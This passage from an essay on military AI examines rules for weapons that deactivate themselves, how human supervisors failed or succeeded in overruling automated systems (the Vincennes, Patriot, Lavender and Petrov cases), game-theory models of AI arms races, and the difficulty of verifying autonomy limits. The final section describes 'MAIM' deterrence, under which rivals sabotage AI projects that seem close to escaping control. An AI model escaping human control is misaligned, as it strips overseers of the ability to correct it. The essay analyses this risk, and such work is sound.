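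The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent. The request seems fair, because the directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish which weapons passed, failed or received a waiver.

All this describes the January 2023 text, which may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since changed the duty to break off an attack. Other recent guidance points towards more autonomy. The revised targeting doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

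Some gaps in the old directive need attention. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. This is partly right, since the directive requires rigorous tests but leaves the detailed standards to several Pentagon offices. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This broader definition would matter for shutdown, because aborting one drone doesn't stop a targeting system from sending another.

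### Drifting mines and missed torpedoes

Governments have required weapons to stop themselves before. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that exploded on contact with a ship, and many broke loose. China's delegate told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that drifting mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese civilians on fishing boats and coastal ships. The conference adopted a convention with three rules on how such weapons must be built:

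- A mine without an anchor must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

The rule for unanchored mines is close to a requirement to hold fire when contact is lost, because its one-hour limit starts when human control ends. An hour is reasonable for a weapon that drifts. A mine in a two-knot current travels 3.7 kilometres in that time, while a V2U drone covers the same distance in less than four minutes. To keep a drone within the same area, a treaty would have to set a limit of minutes.

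Enforcement was weak from the start. The convention provided for no inspectors, and it applied only if every country in a war had joined. States that didn't yet have suitable mines merely promised to convert their stocks as soon as possible. In September 2022 a drifting mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea. The mine had probably broken loose from an anchor, in which case it should have been harmless by then. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the loose mines there.

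### Mines that switch themselves off

The CCW's amended mines protocol, adopted in 1996, is much more precise. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine have all joined it. Its strictest rules cover anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. At least 90 per cent of these mines must self-destruct within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that after 120 days no more than one in a thousand still works.

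If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after 30 days, but no more than 10 after 120 days. The back-up therefore has to disable 990 of those 1,000 mines, or 99 per cent, while the self-destruction mechanism has to destroy 90 per cent of the original 10,000. The higher standard is reasonable because the back-up usually works by letting a battery run out.

The protocol requires these features in scattered anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible". It also allowed states to postpone the anti-personnel standards for up to nine years, and Russia and China did so.

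### Could drones follow the same rules?

Like the mines protocol, a drone treaty could require a deadline, a maximum failure rate and an independent back-up. The deadline would have to be far shorter than the protocol's 30 days, because few drones could still attack anyone after that long.

To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one drone in 1,000 exceeds its limit, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Testing the two mechanisms separately takes far fewer trials. About 30 without a failure can support a failure rate below 10 per cent for the main mechanism, and about 300 can support a rate below 1 per cent for the back-up. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 1,000, but only if the mechanisms fail independently. If both run on the same computer, one bug can disable them together. A sounder back-up would be a separate timer that cuts the power to the detonator.

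A mechanism can also fail more often in combat than in tests. Israel's M85 bomblets, which had self-destruct fuzes, failed about 1 per cent of the time in tests. Specialists who examined strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war put the failure rate at around 10 per cent.

To check compliance, the mines protocol relies on annual reports, meetings and consultations between governments, and it has no inspectors. In wartime, investigators can examine wreckage, as Ukrainian specialists did with the Molniya, but Russia could easily start encrypting its software. An army could also pass an inspection and then remove the limit in the next software update. A separate timer would be easier to verify, since an investigator who recovered one could test it without reading the rest of the software, but that test would prove little about the thousands of other drones.

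States may follow some of these rules without much checking because they benefit from them. An army that plans to advance across its own scattered mines wants them to stop working on schedule. Limits on time and area likewise help keep a drone from turning back and attacking the troops who launched it, so they are the easiest rules to copy. A rule that drones must hold fire soon after losing contact would be much harder to agree on, because any enemy with a good jammer could stop an obedient state's drones from attacking. The closest precedent, the Hague rule on unanchored mines, left the weapon dangerous for up to an hour.

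## Do human supervisors intervene in time?

A reliable way to stop a weapon is useless if nobody uses it. A human supervisor often has only seconds to overrule a machine that is usually right. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from air defence and missile warning, where they have had to keep up with computers for decades. The older cases didn't involve modern AI, but the people in them faced much the same problem as someone supervising an autonomous weapon today.

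### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, combines a long-range radar with computers and display screens. It left the decision to fire to the captain, Will Rogers.

The ship's radar correctly tracked the airliner climbing away from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, but the crew came to believe it was an F-14 fighter diving at them. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an operator had picked up an identification signal used by Iranian F-14s, but only once. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment did not automatically follow the airliner away from the airport. Later,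 a petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed, while his own read-out showed it climbing.

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided, but he was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of his guns had jammed. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited for better evidence. Once the aircraft was within about ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide. The first report that it was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

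The officer advising Rogers on air defence could have caught the mistake by glancing at the console in front of him, but he told the inquiry he'd had no reason to doubt the men reporting to him. Medical experts suggested that the petty officer had been so sure of an attack that his mind rejected data that didn't fit. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more mechanical explanation, that the Aegis computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about the old number, he was given data for the American jet, which really was descending. Both explanations could be true, since a confusing display is more likely to mislead people who already expect an attack.

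The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist thought the report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude reading might not have saved the airliner.

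*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that in this case Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official inquiry contradicts this. Crowe wrote that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, so the crew had no identification to reject. Aegis gave them altitude figures, which they misread or didn't check.

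The Sides, an American frigate nearby, provides a clearer case of misplaced trust. Its captain, David Carlson, saw that the contact was climbing and giving off none of an F-14's electronic emissions, and concluded that it was an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that a ship with Aegis had better information than he did.

### Patriot's false missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries, which fire guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. In March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait after classifying it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In April, a Patriot hit an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

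The public summary of an inquiry by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, does not include how long the crews had to respond. As a rough guide, a missile flying at one kilometre per second covers 50 kilometres in 50 seconds. A crew that believed the label on the screen would have thought it had about a minute, and that waiting might get everyone in the battery killed.

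The board found that the Patriots ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach makes sense against a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles during a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries were also poorly connected to the rest of the air defences, and some had only a weak link to their own battalion headquarters.

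The crews were not well prepared to make up for this. The Register (2004) quotes a British report that described the troops who shot down the Tornado as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at following other air traffic.

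With so many friendly aircraft, even very accurate software would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it recognised all nine missiles and mistook one in a thousand of the 41,000 friendly flights for a missile. It would raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so an operator who believed every alarm would be wrong 82 per cent of the time. The real Patriots did far better, but with so many flights even a tiny error rate can lead to a death.

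Doubting every alarm would have been dangerous too. The Patriots stopped at least eight of the nine ballistic missiles, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The board still recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crews did, or to do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is reliable. Kahn and her co-authors cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore make supervisors less likely to catch the errors that remain.

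Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to AI in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

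In most rounds the participant then received advice and could change the answer. The advice came from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, either extensively tested or still in testing. It was right or wrong at random. The table gives the estimated chance that someone changed their answer after advice from the AI:

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
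|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background deferred most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Harder rounds also made people switch more often, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from AI.

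These percentages understate how much people deferred. The advice was right at random half the time, so it would have contradicted a participant's first answer in about half the rounds, however accurate the participant was. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, a 25 per cent chance of switching means they switched in about half of the disagreements, and the 16 per cent for people with the most background means they switched in about a third.

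However, switching was not always a mistake. Participants got only slightly more than half of the practice rounds right, so many were close to guessing, and the advice was no worse than a guess. The experiment is better evidence of how readily people defer to AI than of how much harm deferring does.

### Twenty seconds a name

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that officers in Gaza had approved targets proposed by Lavender, a decision-support system, after very brief checks. In the passage Longreads (2024) excerpted, a source said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure it was a man. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched the features of a militant. Its list reportedly included as many as 37,000 people at one point, and the sources said intelligence officers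 knew it was only 90 per cent accurate. The sources were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected the account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that the "system" is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to check each target independently.

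The military and the sources contradict each other about what the software did. Their accounts of the checks are easier to reconcile, because the military described what its rules require, while the sources described what officers did. Kahn and her co-authors think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* takes the reports more seriously and attributes the hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and tired analysts. The claim that checks took 20 seconds should be treated as a serious but unproven allegation.

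If the allegation is true, the time limit was the army's choice rather than a technical requirement. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, 20 analysts would need about 39 eight-hour days, which a large intelligence service could manage. If 90 per cent accuracy means that one name in ten was wrong, the list contained 3,700 mistakes. The reported check, confirming that the person was male, would miss every mistake that concerned a man.

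The United States faces similar pressure. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American Army corps, using the Maven Smart System to help find and identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If the number of targets stays the same, each of the 20 has about a hundred times as many to judge.

### Can training and better screens help?

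Many officers would reply that these are failures of training and design, which armies can fix. The best recent evidence for this comes from West Point, the American military academy, where Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of the rounds with advice, compared with 23 per cent for the other group.

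The cadets were also more selective. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was supposedly well tested as when it was still in testing, while the public's behaviour hardly changed. The cadets' selectivity is encouraging, because operators should pay attention to whether a system has been properly tested.

The comparison doesn't prove that training made the difference. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public only 52 per cent, so the cadets had better reason to trust their own judgement. Far more of the cadets were men, and in the earlier study women switched somewhat more often. These two differences would explain only about two of the nine percentage points, going by the estimates in Horowitz and Kahn. But the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.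 The authors think training is a likely cause but say they can't prove it.

A survey also leaves out much of what makes supervision hard. The cadets were not tired or under fire, and their answers put no lives at risk. The crew of the Vincennes had trained together too, and the adviser who failed to look at his console was an experienced officer. The Patriot crews' training made matters worse, because the Army had taught them to trust the software.

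Better displays may also help. After the Vincennes disaster, Crowe recommended considering a large-screen display that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so the captain would not have to rely on someone calling it out. Research cited in the West Point study found that the most effective designs make users check a machine's answer for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. But checking takes time that users often don't have.

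### One operator and 200 drones

Suppose one operator supervises 200 attack drones, about as many as a single operator controlled in a Chinese demonstration, and needs ten seconds to look at each drone's video, judge its target and decide whether to call it off. Checking all 200 takes about 33 minutes. If the drones pick their targets 5 kilometres away and approach at 100 kilometres per hour, they arrive in three minutes, which gives the operator time to check only 18 of them.

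If the operator must approve each attack, the other 182 drones have to wait, and the swarm loses most of its military value. If the operator only has a veto, those drones attack without anyone having looked at their targets. An army under pressure will probably prefer the veto, and it can still truthfully say that a human supervised the attack.

The army could add people, but it would need 12 operators to check every drone in time. It could start the checks earlier, but at their speed the drones would have to pick their targets about 56 kilometres away. It could also shorten each check to 0.9 seconds, but that is hardly enough time to see what is in the picture.

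It would be more practical to have the software send the operator the 18 cases in which it has the lowest confidence. This works well if those cases include its mistakes, but it doesn't help when the software is confidently wrong, as Patriot's seems to have been when it labelled a Tornado jet as a missile.

The operator could also have a single command that calls off the whole swarm. If 10 of the 200 drones have chosen wrong targets, 18 random checks have about a 62 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But the operator would then have to give up 190 good attacks to stop the bad ones, and might decide that the error was isolated. The 62 per cent figure also assumes that the operator never gets tired and judges every target correctly. Research on reliable machines suggests that the operator would probably check less carefully after several attacks without a mistake.

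### Stanislav Petrov's alarm

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow when the computers reported an American missile launch, then four more. The system rated the reliability of the warning as "highest". According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he told its Russian Service that no rule limited how long he could think, but that he knew every second of delay took time away from the leadership. He called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He had to wait 23 minutes to be sure that no missiles had landed.

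According to Physics Today, his main reason was the number of missiles, since he expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage rather than five. He also doubted the satellite system, and ground radar operators saw nothing. The strength of the warning also made him suspicious, because he found it hard to believe that it had passed nearly 30 levels of checks.

Petrov had more time than Rogers and a second set of sensors, and the alarm didn't look like the attack he had learned to expect. By contrast, intelligence had warned the Vincennes crew of an Iranian attack that weekend, so the false report matched what they feared. Even with these advantages, Petrov put the odds of a false alarm at only 50–50, and he thought the other officers on his team, who had purely military educations, would have reported an attack.

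The common claim that Stanislav Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably an exaggeration. The computers sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and several command centres above him would have assessed it. Soviet plans at the time probably also called for firing back only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. His judgement was still valuable, but other people could have corrected him if he was wrong.

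American officers had caught a similar error in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip put false missile attacks on their warning screens. They checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Such checks may be harder with AI. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people usually don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain that it is right. Petrov could judge whether an attack with five missiles made sense. If a model combined many sources into one verdict, an officer might have no independent information to check it against.

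### Perimeter and the fear of a first strike

The Soviet Union also built a system for the case in which no senior commander was left to decide. Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s, is often called the "Dead Hand". Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, notably the retired colonel Valery Yarynich, and from David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. By their accounts it works roughly like this:

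1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on. In peacetime it cannot order a launch.
2. Sensors look for the shaking, light and radiation of nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
3. If the sensors detect explosions and the links to the top command have gone dead, authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
4. If those officers decide to go ahead, they launch command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

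Perimeter is mostly automatic up to the last decision, which officers make. Soviet planners reportedly considered a version without the officers and rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on duty. Outsiders don't know how much Russia has changed it since, and there is no public evidence that AI makes any of its decisions.

States want such a system mainly because they fear a decapitation strike, an attack that kills the leaders before they can order retaliation. In the early 1980s the Soviet leadership worried that American missiles in West Germany could reach its command centres within minutes. If an enemy believes that killing a few dozen people would prevent retaliation, it has a reason to strike first. A system that allows retaliation after their deaths removes that reason, but only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet Union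 kept Perimeter secret.

Yarynich also argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. Leaders who fear they are about to lose the ability to retaliate may fire on a doubtful warning. With Perimeter, they could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. That is a good argument as long as the sensors work and the leaders remember to switch the system off. But an accidental nuclear explosion combined with a communications failure could look like a decapitation strike to the officers in the bunker, who would have nobody to ask.

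A state can prepare for the death of its leaders with less automation than Russia's Perimeter system. Every new British prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of nuclear-armed submarines what to do if the government has been destroyed. In both countries, the final decision rests with a few isolated officers. The United States and China endorsed the principle in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and even Perimeter, as published accounts describe it, would fit that principle. If Russia replaced its bunker officers with software, other governments would struggle to find out.

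## Would rival powers hold back?

A government that can't see what its rivals have automated has to guess whether they would stop if it did, and it usually guesses that they wouldn't. Even a government that trusted its rivals to stop would have a reason to keep building, because it would get ahead of them. If they kept building, it would fall behind by stopping, so building looks better whatever the rivals do. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it describes military AI depends on what each side would gain or lose, which differs a lot between a cheap drone, an automatic system for launching nuclear missiles and a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human.

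### The argument as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to build attack drones that nobody can recall. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them, on an arbitrary scale. The numbers are the same from the other country's side.

| This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 5 | 1 |

A country gets two more points by building than by holding back if its rival holds back, and one more if its rival builds. Both countries therefore build and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

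Arms races last for years, though, so each side can punish the other for cheating. Suppose each country holds back as long as the other does, but builds for ever once it catches the other building. The weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one is w, which reflects both the government's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Lasting restraint is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − w). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + w ÷ (1 − w). Multiplying both totals by (1 − w) shows that restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5.

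If the rival needs two rounds to notice cheating, the cheat collects 5 twice. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4w², so w has to be at least about 0.71. If cheating stays hidden for ten rounds, w has to be at least about 0.93. Suppose a round is a year, and a government sees a one-in-three chance each year that war will end the arrangement. Its w is then at most about 0.67. It would hold back if the rival would notice its cheating after one year, but not if it could hide the cheating for two.

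A leader who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate permanently gives later rounds almost no weight, so the threat of punishment does little to deter cheating. If the punishment lasts for ever, a single false report of cheating would also end the restraint permanently.

### When the weapon also threatens its owner

Some weapons are so dangerous to their owners that even the first country to build one would be worse off than if both countries had held back. Suppose each country scores 4 if both hold back. If only one builds, it scores 3 and its rival scores 0. If both build, each scores 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

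A government now does best by holding back if its rival does too, but holding back alone is still the worst result. If a government thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and building is worth 3p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore the better choice if p is above 50 per cent. An inspection that raised a government's confidence in its rival's restraint from 40 to 60 per cent would change its decision, though it would not do so in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

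Automatic nuclear launch is probably closest to an assurance game. A false alarm could destroy the country that owned the system, and saving a few minutes is worth little by comparison. But a government that fears a decapitation strike may value those minutes much more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

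Drones without a link are a harder case. The United States and China in peacetime seem to face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint is possible if each side can detect cheating quickly. Russia and Ukraine may be in a worse situation. A prisoner's dilemma assumes that both countries would be better off if neither had the drones, but an army short of soldiers may prefer a war in which both sides have them. Game theorists call a game with this preference deadlock. Threatening to build the drones in return would not deter a country that already prefers that both sides have them.

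Limits on time and area need no trust at all, since an army benefits from them even if the enemy ignores them.

### Racing to the precipice

The most disputed question is which game fits superintelligence. The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of care.

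In an example with two teams, each team's ability can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each does best by choosing a care level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If both abilities are public, the leader sets its care level equal to its lead, because any more care would let a reckless rival overtake it. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises to 67 per cent.

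Openness therefore may not calm a race. Knowing that a rival has kept a promise can support restraint, but knowing exactly how close the rival is can encourage recklessness. Hostility matters even more in this example. If each team considered the other's safe victory half as good as its own, and neither knew its own ability or the other's, both would take full safety precautions.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend this work with a model in which two states either race or pause, and the loss from a catastrophe can exceed the whole value of winning. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing none. A simplified version with two evenly matched states shows why this matters:

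1. Count winning as 1, losing as 0 and a catastrophe as −C for both states.
2. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5.
3. A state that races while the other pauses wins unless there is a catastrophe. That is worth 0.85 − 0.15C.
4. Racing alone is therefore better than pausing together only if C is below about 2.3.

The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if C is lower than that, and in an assurance game if it is higher. In an assurance game, each state would rather pause if the other does, but will still race if its rival races, because pausing alone means certain defeat and doesn't remove the risk that the rival causes a catastrophe.

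The result depends heavily on the risk estimate. If leaders put the risk at 1 per cent instead of 15, a catastrophe would have to be 49 times as bad as winning is good before they preferred a joint pause. Roussel and colleagues based their 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its main point still holds, which is that two leaders who want the same things can disagree about whether to race simply because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

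In the full model, the states may also be unequal. The leading state may then pause because it fears a catastrophe, while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this result "subversion".

### Inspecting software

Cold War treaties mostly limited weapons and tests that the other side could see. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Seismometers could pick up many underground tests, but the two sides couldn't agree on enough inspections to tell small tests from earthquakes. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count.

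Satellite images can show drones only when they are in the open, and can't show whether they are autonomous. Two drones may differ only in a single software setting that determines whether they wait for a person's approval, so an inspector couldn't tell them apart without reading the code. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) notes that autonomy can be as simple as a sensor, some computing power and a payload that the computer can release.

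Inspectors would have more trouble with changes to drone software than with the number of drones. If one per cent of an army's 100,000 drones ran forbidden software, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the army could install different software the night after they left. Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the installed software with that of an approved version, but someone would first have to examine the approved version, which could show a rival how to fool the software. Inspectors would also have to repeat the comparison after every update, and drone software changes constantly in Ukraine.

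*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of an expert workshop, reports that governments have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. Focusing on hardware does little to limit small drones, since a suitable computer costs a few hundred dollars and has many civilian uses.

A ban on using autonomy, rather than having it, would avoid some of these difficulties. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Simmons-Edler and colleagues to prohibit the "human-independent use" of autonomous weapons and to agree on levels of autonomy. Investigators could then look for evidence of a violation after an attack. The strike in Zaporizhzhia shows that this evidence can be slow to gather and incomplete, even with wreckage and unencrypted code.

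The training of the largest AI models may be easier to check, because it takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. Governments would need ways to check chips without exposing commercial or military secrets. They should also start early with an incomplete inspection system whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will.

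The New Indian Express objects that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. This is true, but Baker assumes that inspectors can get inside. The technology they would need isn't ready, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, urges the United States to develop it faster so that governments that distrust each other can make agreements. Even with that technology, inspectors who verified a pause in training would not learn what software the two armies had put on their drones.

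### Lasers, anthrax and submarines

No authority above states can enforce an arms agreement. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that states rely on reciprocity instead, because a state that breaks a rule can expect others to break it too. The paper lists blinding lasers and biological weapons among the successes of arms control, and says success depends partly on clear lines between what is allowed and what is banned.

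Restraint on blinding lasers has lasted. In 1995 a Chinese state company was offering a portable laser that could injure eyes from kilometres away, and the US Army was developing a laser that could have done the same. That October, states adopted a protocol to the CCW that bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The Americans cancelled their project the same month, and there is no good evidence that any army has since made such lasers a regular weapon. Yet the protocol provides for no inspectors, and the line it draws isn't especially clear, since armies may still use lasers to measure distances or dazzle sensors, and some of these can damage eyes too. The rule probably lasted because armies had little to gain by breaking it. A soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot that person, and no army wanted its own soldiers blinded.

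The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme, partly through an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. *Confidence-Building Measures* lists the convention among treaties with third-party verification, but the convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Vaccine and weapons laboratories also use much the same equipment, a problem similar to the one with drone software.

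Limits on submarine warfare broke down openly in the Second World War. Under the London rules of 1930 and 1936, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship until it had brought the passengers and crew to safety. Germany accepted these rules in 1936, but a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning on 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war. Germany dropped the remaining limits in stages over the following months. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

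This rule failed even though cheating was easy to see. Submarines survive by staying hidden, but the rule required them to surface, where an armed merchant ship could shoot at them or radio their position. They also had no room for the people they were supposed to rescue.

These three cases suggest, but can't prove, that the military value of cheating matters more than whether others can see it. Inspections would have helped most with biological weapons, where cheating was tempting but not vital to winning a war. A rule that drones must keep their link to an operator looks uncomfortably like the submarine rule. An army that followed it would lose an attack every time the enemy jammed the link, and breaking it would be much harder to detect than sinking a ship.

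### Holding back alone

Jamming best illustrates the argument that unilateral restraint invites defeat. If only one side gives up drones that work without a radio link, its drones will fail wherever the enemy has a good jammer, while its own jammers won't stop the enemy's drones. It would lose more soldiers fighting for the same ground. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument about superintelligence. In a passage that Roussel and colleagues quote, it warns that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

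Being first is not always an advantage. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should compete for the greatest benefit from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts react to one another quickly. When such systems include AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, people have even less time to notice and correct an error.

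Suppose one country adopts AI at once and gains 10 points a year but loses 4 to accidents, for a net gain of 6. A more careful country starts two years later, gains the same 10 and loses only 1, for a net gain of 9. The careful country catches up six years after the first country started, when both have 36 points, and leads from then on.

Jackson is writing about AI in the economy and government, not weapons, but haste can also harm armies. The automation of the Patriot missile system killed three allied airmen in 2003 and does not seem to have been necessary against so few enemy missiles. The weakness of Jackson's argument is that it assumes the careful country will survive the first six years. That is a reasonable assumption for the United States or China in peacetime, but a much riskier one for Ukraine.

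A country can also safely give up a weapon if another one does the same job. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. The Soviet Union then cheated on the treaty for about two decades, but this did the United States little harm because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A country that renounced autonomous drones would likewise be safer if it had plenty of fibre-optic drones, artillery or interceptors.

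### Deterrence by sabotage

If neither trust nor inspections can stop a rival, a government might threaten to shut down the rival's AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such threats may soon restrain the major powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War threat of devastating retaliation for any nuclear attack.

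In their account, each power watches the other's largest AI projects. If one seems close to giving its owner dominance, or to escaping control, the rival sabotages it. The rival might begin covertly, then move to open cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. Because each side expects this, neither starts such a project. The three say they are describing incentives states already have, not calling for attacks.

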